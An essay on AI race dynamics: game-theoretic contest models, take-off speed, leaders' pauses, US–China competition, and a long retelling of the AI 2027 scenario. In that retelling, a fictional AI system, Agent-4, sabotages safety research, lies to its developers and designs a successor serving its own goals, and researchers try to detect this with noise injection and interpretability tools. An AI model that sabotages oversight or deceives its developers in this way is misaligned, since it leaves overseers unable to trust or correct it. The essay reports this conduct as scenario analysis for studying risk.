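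A second prize for a useful but not dominant system raises investment. If it is worth 0.3 and the team's highest chance of getting only that prize is 0.5, it adds 0.15 to a, and investment rises to 4.5. One proposal based on the model is for governments to offer such prizes by buying AI systems that meet safety conditions, partly because higher stakes might leave fewer teams able to compete. But teams in the model don't choose how safe to be, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the extra investment also makes the winner more dangerous. The model also has only one round, so the second prize goes to a team that misses the main one and can't be a step toward it.

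### A worked example with transformative AI and superintelligence

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the standard lottery contest, often called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each unit of effort works like a lottery ticket. If two competitors spend x and y on a prize worth V, the first one's expected gain is

$$V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x$$

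Each competitor stops adding effort when one more unit adds exactly as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. The competitors are identical, so x = y and each spends V/4.

Suppose that transformative AI is worth 10 to whoever builds it first and that superintelligence is worth 100. Let q, the persistence of a lead, be the chance that the leader at the first transformative AI also wins the second stage if both sides make equal efforts. One way to build this in is to give each of the leader's tickets a weight of q and each of the follower's a weight of 1 − q. The leader's chance is then

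$$\frac{qx}{qx + (1-q)y}$$

Both competitors again choose the same effort, and it comes to

$$\text{second-stage effort} = 100\,q(1-q)$$

The leader wins the final prize of 100 with probability q, and its expected gain after subtracting its effort is 100q². The follower's is 100(1 − q)². Being ahead when the second stage begins is therefore worth the difference, 100(2q − 1).

In the first stage, the competitors are therefore fighting for the 10 and for this advantage. Since each spends a quarter of what is at stake,

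$$\text{first-stage effort} = \frac{10 + 100(2q-1)}{4}$$

| Persistence of a lead (q) | First-stage effort per side | Second-stage effort per side | First-stage effort if superintelligence is then valued at only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 18.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.79 | 17 | 16.6 | 3.95 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

If an early lead is no help later (q = 0.5), the competitors fight for transformative AI only for its own modest value, then start level in the contest for superintelligence. If the leader almost always stays ahead, most of the struggle for superintelligence takes place before the first transformative AI exists, and little effort goes into the second stage. Effort is equal in the two stages when q is about 0.79, and above that it peaks in the first.

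The value of transformative AI has a smaller effect on this crossover, which would be at about 0.81 if transformative AI were worth nothing and about 0.68 if it were worth 50. The early prize would have to be worth as much as the final one for the first stage to be at least as intense as the second at every q from 0.5 up.

Competitors' beliefs in the first stage matter much more. Suppose they credit superintelligence with a tenth of its value, perhaps because they doubt anyone can build it, and recognise the full value only after transformative AI arrives. At q = 0.95, first-stage effort then falls from 25 to 4.75 (last column of the table). Competition is now more intense in the second stage at every q between 0.5 and 0.95. The early-peak view therefore holds only if leads last and competitors take superintelligence seriously before they reach the first threshold.

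They may also be wrong about persistence. If both expect q to be 0.95, each spends 25 in the first stage. If the early lead then turns out not to help, each spends another 25 in the second, so the contest that looked decisive is followed by an equally intense one.

In the second stage of the lottery contest, both sides always make the same effort, and a large lead makes both reduce it, whereas in some other models the laggard quits. The theory of patent races suggests that a real follower would slow down more than the leader. The example can't show that difference, but total effort in it does fall as the second stage becomes more one-sided.

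### How far away the goal is

Effort may also depend on how far away a prize is. In the evolutionary models, developers copy successful strategies, and ignoring safety is most advantageous when supremacy is near. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts derive separate conditions for when safe behaviour spreads and when it would be best for the group. These conditions can differ, so safe behaviour may fail to spread even when everyone would be better off with it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which examines developers linked in networks, notes that the behaviour best for the group also changes with the time-scale of the race.

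A distant prize influences a developer less than a near one because the developer also earns money and runs risks on the way. A prize of 100 five rounds away adds 20 to the average round, but one 50 rounds away adds only 2, so ordinary sales and the danger of a setback count for more. Before the first transformative AI, that threshold may be near and superintelligence distant. If AI then speeds up research enough, superintelligence becomes near as well. Pressure to skip precautions could therefore rise once before each threshold, although these models include only one goal and do not test that sequence.

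### When the assumptions change

The efforts in the two-stage example are totals for each stage, and the stages may differ greatly in length. At q = 0.79, the totals are almost equal. If the first stage takes three years and the second takes one, monthly effort is nearly three times as high in the second. Monthly effort can therefore peak in the second stage even when most of the total effort comes in the first.

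With three evenly matched competitors instead of two, each would spend about 22 rather than 25 on a prize of 100, but their combined effort would rise from 50 to about 67. A third laboratory could therefore intensify the overall race while giving each participant slightly less reason to spend.

Effort is also a poor proxy for safety. The example could predict which precautions developers would drop only if it included a separate choice of safety level and a loss from disaster, as the models with one finish line do.

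The value of the prizes may also change. Suppose governments take over both projects after the first transformative AI and value superintelligence at 500. At q = 0.95, each side's second-stage effort rises from 4.75 to 23.75, almost as much as each company's effort in the first stage. If the companies had foreseen this and also valued superintelligence at 500, they would have put more effort into winning the early lead too.

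The competitors in the example can't make deals, although they would often gain from them. Two rivals who are level in the second stage each spend 25 and still have an even chance of winning. If both spent nothing and tossed a coin for superintelligence, each would be better off by 25. But either could win with a very small secret effort, so the deal would depend on verification, as restraint does in the RAND model.

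The competitors also cannot attack each other. At q = 0.95, the follower can expect only 0.25 from the second stage, so it has little reason to invest in research. If it could make the contest even again by sabotaging the leader's data centres, its expected gain would rise to 25. The race could then become most hostile after spending had already peaked.

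## Why might pressure be greatest when the first transformative AI arrives?

In the two-stage example, effort peaked before the first transformative AI only if leads lasted and competitors took superintelligence seriously beforehand. The case for an early peak includes reasons to expect both conditions, and reasons to expect pressure to fall once someone had built transformative AI. Most of it comes from Nick Bostrom and Holden Karnofsky. They were asking how developers could handle advanced AI safely, not when competition would peak, and some of their work suggests a later peak.

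### Why the first threshold could settle the contest

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats the speed at which an AI improves as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort, but past a "crossover" point the AI supplies most of it, and an intelligence explosion can begin. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of this part of the book, Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that the "take-off" to superintelligence will probably be fast or medium-paced, though he does not rule out a slow one.

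How much a lead is worth depends on how long the take-off lasts. A leader four months ahead would finish a six-week take-off before the runner-up started, but if the take-off lasted five years, both would be in it for most of that time. Even then, the lead may matter more than it used to. If automated research runs ten times as fast as human research, a four-month lead at the threshold gives the leader 40 months of progress, at the old pace, before its rival gets there. Competitors who foresee this have a strong reason to try to reach the threshold first.

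Many people reject the premise. *Superintelligence 6* does not accept the argument for a fast take-off, which it describes as one of the most controversial in the book. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the opposing view before arguing against it. On that view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and no project can out-invent the rest of the world. Progress spreads through trade and theft, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and coalitions form against the leader. But a company that wrongly expects the threshold to be decisive will still race for it, as in the two-stage example.

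A very fast take-off also makes the early-peak view less interesting. If only six weeks separate the first transformative AI from superintelligence, it makes practically no difference which of them the pressure peaks at. The two views differ only if the take-off lasts months or years, and then whoever builds transformative AI first is less certain to stay ahead.

Competitors may not face a single threshold. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI will probably change many aspects of the world before the biggest challenges arrive, for instance through faster economic growth or advanced robotics. A company might then be first to one transformative capability but not to another. The argument that pressure peaks early is strongest for the automation of AI research, because that capability could make all the others arrive sooner.

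### Fear of the worst case

Before the first transformative AI arrives, nobody knows how large an advantage it will give, so even a small chance of a huge advantage can account for most of the pressure. For example, a company might think there is a 10 percent chance that coming second means being permanently dominated by the winner, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. Otherwise, it would lose only some customers, which it counts as a loss of 10. Being first is then worth 109 to the company on average, and 100 of that comes from the small chance of permanent domination.

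Once someone crosses the threshold, their rivals begin to learn how high the stakes are. There is a 90 percent chance that the stakes are 10, in which case pressure drops by about 90 percent. There is a 10 percent chance that they are 1,000. In that case, the race is over if the leader is already out of reach, but if rivals can still catch up, they have about nine times as much reason to hurry as before. Uncertainty therefore makes an early peak likely in this example, but it doesn't rule out a much higher one later.

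The pressure falls only if rivals quickly learn what the leader's system can do. If the leader conceals this, rivals may assume the system is more capable than it is, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work showing that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. But openness can also add to the pressure, since, as Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) warns, news of an impressive system could spur less careful developers to race harder.

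Uncertainty about who will win can also help rivals to cooperate. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, notes that rivals do well to make agreements early, while none of them knows who will benefit most. But early on, few people consider the project important enough to need an agreement. Restraint may therefore be hardest shortly before the first transformative AI arrives, when everyone understands the stakes and several competitors still think they can win.

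### How a leader can spend its lead

After the first transformative AI arrives, a leader whose lead grows can take more safety precautions without being overtaken, as in Armstrong's model.

Bostrom described the mechanism in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose an AI works, but its developers need another six months to make it controllable. In a tight race, a team that takes those six months may lose the lead to a less careful one, and with enough competitors at least one will probably skip the safeguards. A team with a year's lead can finish the work and still be in front. It can also accept safeguards that make its AI worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it while looking for a better method and still stay ahead.

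Karnofsky compares the AI race to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers. A careful developer has to move slowly enough to avoid the mines but fast enough that a careless one does not get ahead. He says the leader should test its systems, show others how dangerous these systems could be, protect them from theft and, once it trusts them, use them to defend against the systems of less careful developers.

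*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* describes an imaginary company called Magma that believes it can build transformative AI within a year. A "nearcast" assumes that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable, and it spends that time on safety and security. It also makes deals with other companies, which might range from sharing information to a merger. If rivals own shares in Magma, they profit from its success and have less reason to overtake it.

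*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to save the lead until AGI arrives. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before then, because researchers cannot yet study the system that matters. Once AGI exists, he expects a "safety windfall" lasting some weeks or months, in which researchers learn very fast by probing the real system and using it for safety research. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year, slow to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years, and then almost stop. A pause is therefore worth most just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely.

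The table illustrates the difference with invented rates. In it, launching the AI would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety work reduces this risk by 20 percent a year before AGI and by 90 percent a year just after it.

| Length of pause | Remaining risk, pause before AGI | Remaining risk, pause just after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 6% |
| 12 months | 16% | 2% |

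Waiting also has a cost in Bostrom's analysis, because people go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. In his simplest timing model, the delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

Here p is the chance that an AI launched now would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ today and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400, which correspond to 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life. At the faster rate of safety progress in the table, the best delay is about 15 months, which would cut the risk to about 1 percent. A developer that is three months ahead of a determined rival can cut it only to 11 percent before the rival catches up.

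Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up on the way to AGI, so that people reach the productive period sooner and can pause there. This is advice on what a single decision-maker should do for people now alive, so it doesn't show that competitors will race hardest early on. He comes closer to a prediction when he says that intense competition drives much of the investment that determines when AGI arrives, while the length of a later pause may be more a matter of deliberate choice.

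### Would the leader really slow down?

A developer may be far ahead without knowing it, because rivals hide their best systems. Bostrom writes that in 2026 it was unclear who was leading, and that any lead was a small number of months. A leader that has to assume the worst about its rivals will treat a one-year lead as if it were a few weeks. It could use up only part of its estimated lead, or offer rivals a joint pause that each can check. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both should suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

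The leader might also prefer to use its lead to go faster. Transformative AI would bring it money and automated researchers, and it could put both into building the next system. Even Magma, which Karnofsky assumes to be well-intentioned, uses its safe systems to help build more advanced ones so that careful developers stay ahead. He regards this as compatible with safety, because a leader with some time to spare can test each system before building on it. But a leader that keeps advancing to protect its position is still under pressure from the race, and a less scrupulous one could describe any acceleration as defensive.

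Whether a leader thinks slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much it expects the extra time to improve safety. Two forecasters worked through the Magma scenario in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*. One gave the company a 25 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56 percent. They estimated that a twofold change in its effort to reduce the risk would alter the risk by only about 3 percent and 0.4 percent respectively. If they are right, a leader gains little by slowing down for extra safety work, but it gains a great deal if safety work on the finished system is as productive as Bostrom hopes.

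Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers understand so little about controlling superintelligence that careful developers would fail as surely as careless ones, and that a lead of a few months therefore cannot make the project safe. A leader who agreed would have reason to stop altogether, which would also end the pressure after the threshold if its rivals stopped too.

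### What the others do

Competitors who are far behind may give up, as laggards do in some of the patent-race models. Others may prefer to make a deal while they still have something to offer, such as chips, customers or a promise to stop racing. Bostrom thinks a rival who catches up during the leader's pause might also agree to pause if the evidence of danger is clear, perhaps with some encouragement from its government.

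But a laggard that has stopped competing in research could turn to theft or force. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in effect steals the AI. In a comment on Katja Grace's reading-group post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets by force than to seize everyone else's. He noted that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. People who think the pressure peaks early can answer that theft and force are hostile but don't involve rushing research, and that the sacrifice of safety may still have peaked. This answer is weaker if the leader responds to the threat by rushing to build defences.

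Companies may also not be thinking about superintelligence at all. A commenter on Karnofsky's nearcast doubted that the leading laboratories knew what they would do with great power in the long run, or that each believed it would use such power better than the others. On this account, much of the racing is psychological, and fairly small incentives might be enough to stop it. If companies care only about the immediate gains from transformative AI, they have less reason to race hard for it and little reason to keep racing afterwards. In the two-stage example with a persistence of 0.95, if competitors never value superintelligence at more than 10, each spends 4.75 before the first transformative AI and less than 0.5 after it. Spending therefore peaks early, but at a low level. It would peak late only if the arrival of transformative AI led competitors to value superintelligence more highly.

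Governments and other institutions will have had more time to prepare by then, and a working system is better evidence than a forecast. Karnofsky imagines an international agency that tracks projects and persuades governments to stop dangerous ones, relying mainly on its reputation for expertise. But in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, he also tells stories in which transformative AI arrives soon and the world has done little to prepare. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could push the work into military projects, and the campaign for a pause could convince governments that AI is worth competing over.

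In Karnofsky's scenario, several actors might make credible attempts at lasting global domination once developers have contained the danger of uncontrolled AI. The contest between companies would have eased by then, but a more political one would replace it.

### When the argument holds

A wide gap in capability does not by itself give the leader time to pause. In the earlier example, a four-month lead grew to 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace, but it remained four months in calendar time. If the leader stops for five months, a rival that speeds up in the same way will overtake it. The leader gains more time to pause only if its rivals take longer than it did to pass through the same stages, perhaps because they have fewer chips or because the leader has stopped publishing its methods.

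The race also has to be close beforehand. If one developer is three years ahead from the start, its rivals may have given up before the first transformative AI arrives, and it has little reason to hurry. If two developers are still within weeks of each other afterwards, neither can stop racing alone. Pressure is most likely to peak at the first transformative AI when several developers have a chance of reaching it first, the winner comes out at least several months ahead, and take-off lasts long enough for that lead to matter.

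The leader must also be able to finish the safety work it wants to do in those months, and its rivals must be able to see that they are behind without deciding to attack. If they cannot see it, the fear that drove them before the threshold will continue after it. Even if the leader slows down, its spending may keep rising because it will need chips to test its system and serve its new customers.

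## Why might pressure keep growing until superintelligence?

If nobody comes out of the first threshold well ahead, the contest for superintelligence is still open, and competitors may push harder than before.

Pressure might keep growing partly because the prize gets larger. A state that is late with superintelligence might lose the means to defend itself, whereas a company that is late with an AI accountant loses customers. More people will also believe in the prize by then, because they will have seen working systems rather than only forecasts. Competitors will also have less time to recover from delays. They can probably make up a lost month with three years to go, but probably not with three months to go.

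The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a company whose directors see a 20 percent chance that anyone can build it soon. If a month's delay lowers the company's chance of being first by one percentage point, the expected loss is 0.2. Once transformative AI exists, the directors are 80 percent sure and a month's delay lowers the company's chance by five points, so the expected loss is 4, twenty times as much. But if one developer is so far ahead that a month changes the odds by only 0.1 points, the expected loss falls to 0.08 even at 80 percent confidence, so the late-peak view depends on the race staying close.

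### What a month is worth when AI does the research

By the arithmetic of the earlier four-month example, a three-month lead at ten times the normal pace is worth 30 months of ordinary progress. The lead stays at three months only if the follower reaches the same pace. If the follower gets stuck at four times the normal pace, it needs seven and a half months to cover those 30 months of progress, and by then the leader has made another 75 months' worth. A lead that grows like this may end the race instead of intensifying it.

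*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, uses a narrower measure of pace. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes ten months' worth of algorithmic progress in one month. But algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from growth in computing power, which does not speed up. Overall progress is then only about five times as fast as normal, so a three-month lead is worth roughly 15 months of progress at the normal pace rather than 30.

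The table uses the scenario's multipliers to show what a developer would lose by stopping for two weeks so that people can check its newest system. The losses are simple arithmetic, assuming the whole project stops.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress lost | Overall progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| January 2027 | 3 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
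| June 2027 | 10 | 20 weeks | 11 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 weeks | 26 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 100 weeks | 51 weeks |

In calendar time, however, the halt shortens the lead by two weeks in every row. A competitor that only wants to finish first has no more reason to skip the check in September 2027 than in early 2026, except that it has less time to recover. The growing losses matter to a competitor that cares how much stronger its rival's system is, as a military planner would.

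The halt may also achieve more. If AI does safety research too, two weeks of it could be worth a year at the old pace. The precautions that increasingly hold up progress are those that depend on people. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what one of the AI systems does in a day, and later systems are even harder to follow. A developer under pressure would be most tempted to drop this human checking.

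Fast progress also uses up the available discoveries sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of research that would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years of human work. At 100 times that speed, it would hit them after 18 to 37 days. A follower three months behind would reach the same limits three months later, closing a gap that had looked large.

### Aschenbrenner and the healthy lead

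Aschenbrenner gave an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. If the United States were only two months ahead of China, it would have no room for caution. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months during the explosion, or move much of its computing power to safety research, and still finish first.

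He did not expect a treaty to relieve the pressure. He argued that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it, they would also see that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Cheating on the nuclear treaties of the 1980s could gain a country little, because each side still had thousands of warheads, but a country that secretly raced to superintelligence might gain everything.

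Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to win by a clear margin. He argued that it should protect its laboratories from theft and build the largest data centres at home. Once its victory was certain, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. And the plan works only if the winner wants to use its lead to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also fear that talk of a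 race could push China into one.

Aschenbrenner answered some of this. He meant the deal to prevent a last desperate attack, and he thought China would make an all-out effort anyway once it saw what AI could do, much as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If so, American restraint would only shrink the US lead.

Whether a national push gives the United States room to pause depends heavily on how China reacts. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and a push would add another year. If China does not respond, the United States can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. If the push provokes a Chinese crash programme that cuts the lead to two months, the United States has paid for the push and would lose its lead if it paused for six months.

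Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. This is good evidence against assuming that a race between states has already begun. It is weaker evidence about what China would do later, because Aschenbrenner too expected China to recognise the stakes only as the systems improved.

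### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through several generations of AI systems. The authors wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and feedback from more than 100 people. OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind. The table shows DeepCent's position at the time of each main decision.

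| Date | DeepCent's position | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months behind | China's leader | To pool the country's AI research |
| August 2027 | 2 months behind | The White House | To keep racing, with plans for strikes on Chinese data centres |
| October 2027 | 2 months behind | OpenBrain's Oversight Committee | Whether to stop using Agent-4, its newest system |
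| November 2027 (race ending) | 3 months behind | The US President | To refuse China's offer of a pause |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | Level | Both governments | To make no agreement |

The gap narrows partly because China steals the weights of an earlier system, Agent-2, in February 2027. By August, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain has 25. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June, so DeepCent is following the same path two months later, as assumed in the lead-time calculation. But DeepCent has only half of OpenBrain's computing power, and in the race ending it falls to three months behind.

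Pressure rises in these months because the acceleration becomes visible. When AI only doubled or tripled the speed of research, officials could dismiss it as a good personal assistant. By August they are asking whether a rival with a six-month lead in AI could leave a country blind and defenceless. China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

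In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that detect what a model is processing also show that deception and takeover come up often. But these tools give false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and build a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that doing so would give China the lead.

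A whistleblower then goes to the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Some researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 might take over. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. By late 2027, China's leader is frightened enough to offer major concessions for a pause, but the President agrees with OpenBrain that there is no reason to stop while the US is winning. Both countries build up AI-designed weapons. Their AI systems then arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 the AI that emerges from it kills almost everyone.

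In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The President has meanwhile forced five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent.

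In this version, safety is therefore sacrificed most in October 2027, but hostility between the states keeps rising. By December, Chinese leaders are considering war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. Even in the more hopeful ending, deciding to be careful makes the race closer and leads the government to intervene more.

AI 2027 depicts a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best human engineer, by March 2027. In July 2025, its authors pushed the median date in their forecast back by 1.5 years. They clarified in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder.

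A slower acceleration could move the peak, though a later start alone would not. The scenario takes about a year to get from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, but it gives a range of up to five times slower or faster. If this took five years, a two-month lead would be a thirtieth of the period instead of a sixth. Rivals would have many chances to overtake each other, and there would be more time for treaties and inspections.

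### When belief is enough

The late-peak view does not require that superintelligence would in fact give its owner dominance. Competitors only have to believe that it might.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies three broad positions in experts' public statements. Under the dominance doctrine, the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and die out or are permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. Many experts hedge between these positions.

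The doctrine a government accepts can change how much danger it will tolerate. Suppose that racing raises a state's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent, and that the state values victory at 100 and loss of control at 0. If it thinks it could live comfortably with a rival's victory, which it values at 80, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 6.5 percent risk of losing control. If it believes the winner will dominate, and values a rival's victory at 5, it will accept a risk of up to about 46 percent. It will accept that risk even if the belief is false.

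Rendall and colleagues see the same danger in a crisis. Even if superintelligence could never destroy a country's nuclear forces, fear of losing them could make leaders quicker to fire. They also quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

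Belief in dominance can also produce an early peak. Amadori and colleagues describe a version in which even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI automates AI research. They cite an Anthropic pitch to investors which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Competitors that believe such a prediction beforehand should race hardest to reach the threshold of automated AI research. Belief in dominance produces a late peak if it spreads only after the first transformative AI arrives, or if nobody pulls away at the threshold and competitors conclude that the decisive lead is still to be won.

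### Would fear or a large lead stop it?

The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop, but they differ on whether people can control it. An impressive new system therefore makes both doctrines more believable, which gives a government more reason to race and more reason to stop. Competitors may decide to stop if the systems become visibly dangerous, but only evidence that people cannot control them favours stopping over racing.

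In *AI 2027*, that evidence is ambiguous and appears only a few weeks before the vote, inside one company. It also persuades the side that is behind more easily than the side that is ahead, which has more to give up. China's leader wants a pause partly because his own experts have alarmed him and partly because he expects to lose.

Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AGI could make governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence can never fail. But no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Laboratories that found a serious fault in their own systems would have a similar reason to tell rivals about it, although doing so might reveal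 their progress.

Some of the people who expect a late peak are trying to prevent it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, presented by *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". It would extend the last stage of development from one year to many, perhaps a decade. The plan makes sense only if pressure is likely to keep rising without a deal and governments can still reach one.

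A large lead might also discourage the followers, as it does in the patent-race models. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the trailing American companies can no longer compete by July 2027, and they lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. DeepCent keeps competing because the Chinese government fears what will happen to it if the United States wins. A company can leave a race that a state feels it has to stay in, so pressure could fall among companies and rise between governments.

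Pressure can also grow with the number of serious competitors. By the start of 2026, several American companies seemed to be close to the front. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a version of the scenario in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027. OpenBrain would then have less room to pause alone than in the original scenario, even if China were far behind.

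### How much a scenario can show

*AI 2027* is not evidence that events will go this way, and it states that "much of this is guesswork". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, although each extra detail makes a story less likely to be true. A story that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true.

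The closeness of the race is also an assumption of the scenario. The two-month gap is the main source of pressure in the October debate, because any proposal for caution means risking a loss. With a two-year gap, the committee could have shelved Agent-4 on the same evidence and kept most of its lead. Someone who expects a gap that large can accept everything else in the scenario and still think that pressure will fall after the first transformative AI.

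## Would an early lead last, and would it be decisive?

The early-peak view assumes that an early lead would last, while the late-peak view requires rivals to still have a chance of winning. In the two-stage example, the peak moved from the later stage to the earlier one when the leader at the first transformative AI had more than about a 79 percent chance of staying ahead.

A lead can also last without being decisive. A laboratory might stay two months ahead for ten years and never be able to dominate anyone. Superintelligence would then be a smaller prize, which would lower total effort in the two-stage example but have much less effect on when effort peaks.

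### How automated research can widen a lead

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on what Forethought's researchers call r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. Discoveries tend to get harder to find, which slows progress. But once AI systems do the research, more efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is greater than 1, the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty and each doubling comes sooner than the last, while if r is less than 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

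With a fixed number of chips, a simple version of this is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = A, \qquad A = R^{\,r}$$

where A is the efficiency of the software, R is the research done so far and t is time. Each doubling of A takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before.

Suppose that the leader's software takes six months to double at first, and that a follower takes the same path three months later.

| r | Time the leader needs for its fifth doubling | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's after four doublings | After eight doublings |
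|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 months | 1.03 times | 1.002 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 2.5 times | 11 times |

The lead is three months throughout. At r = 0.5 it soon gives almost no advantage, but at r = 2 the leader's software is eleven times as efficient as its rival's after about 19 months. The equations assume that r stays constant and that researchers never have to wait for chips to run experiments. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard it as a key uncertainty whether such gains would soon diminish.

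Control of computing power can also increase the number of months by which a developer leads. In these equations, a developer with half the leader's chips takes twice as long for every step. If it starts three months behind and the leader covers a stretch in 12 months, the follower needs 24 months and finishes 15 months after the leader. Real followers usually do better because they can copy the leader.

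### How followers catch up

Following is often easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. A follower also knows which approaches worked, and it can read the leader's published methods, hire the leader's staff and buy from the same suppliers. When Nvidia sells a better chip to several laboratories, none of them gains much on the others.

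A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. This requires only ordinary paid access, but it works only on models that the leader sells. If the leader keeps its best system for its own research, the follower can distil only an older one.

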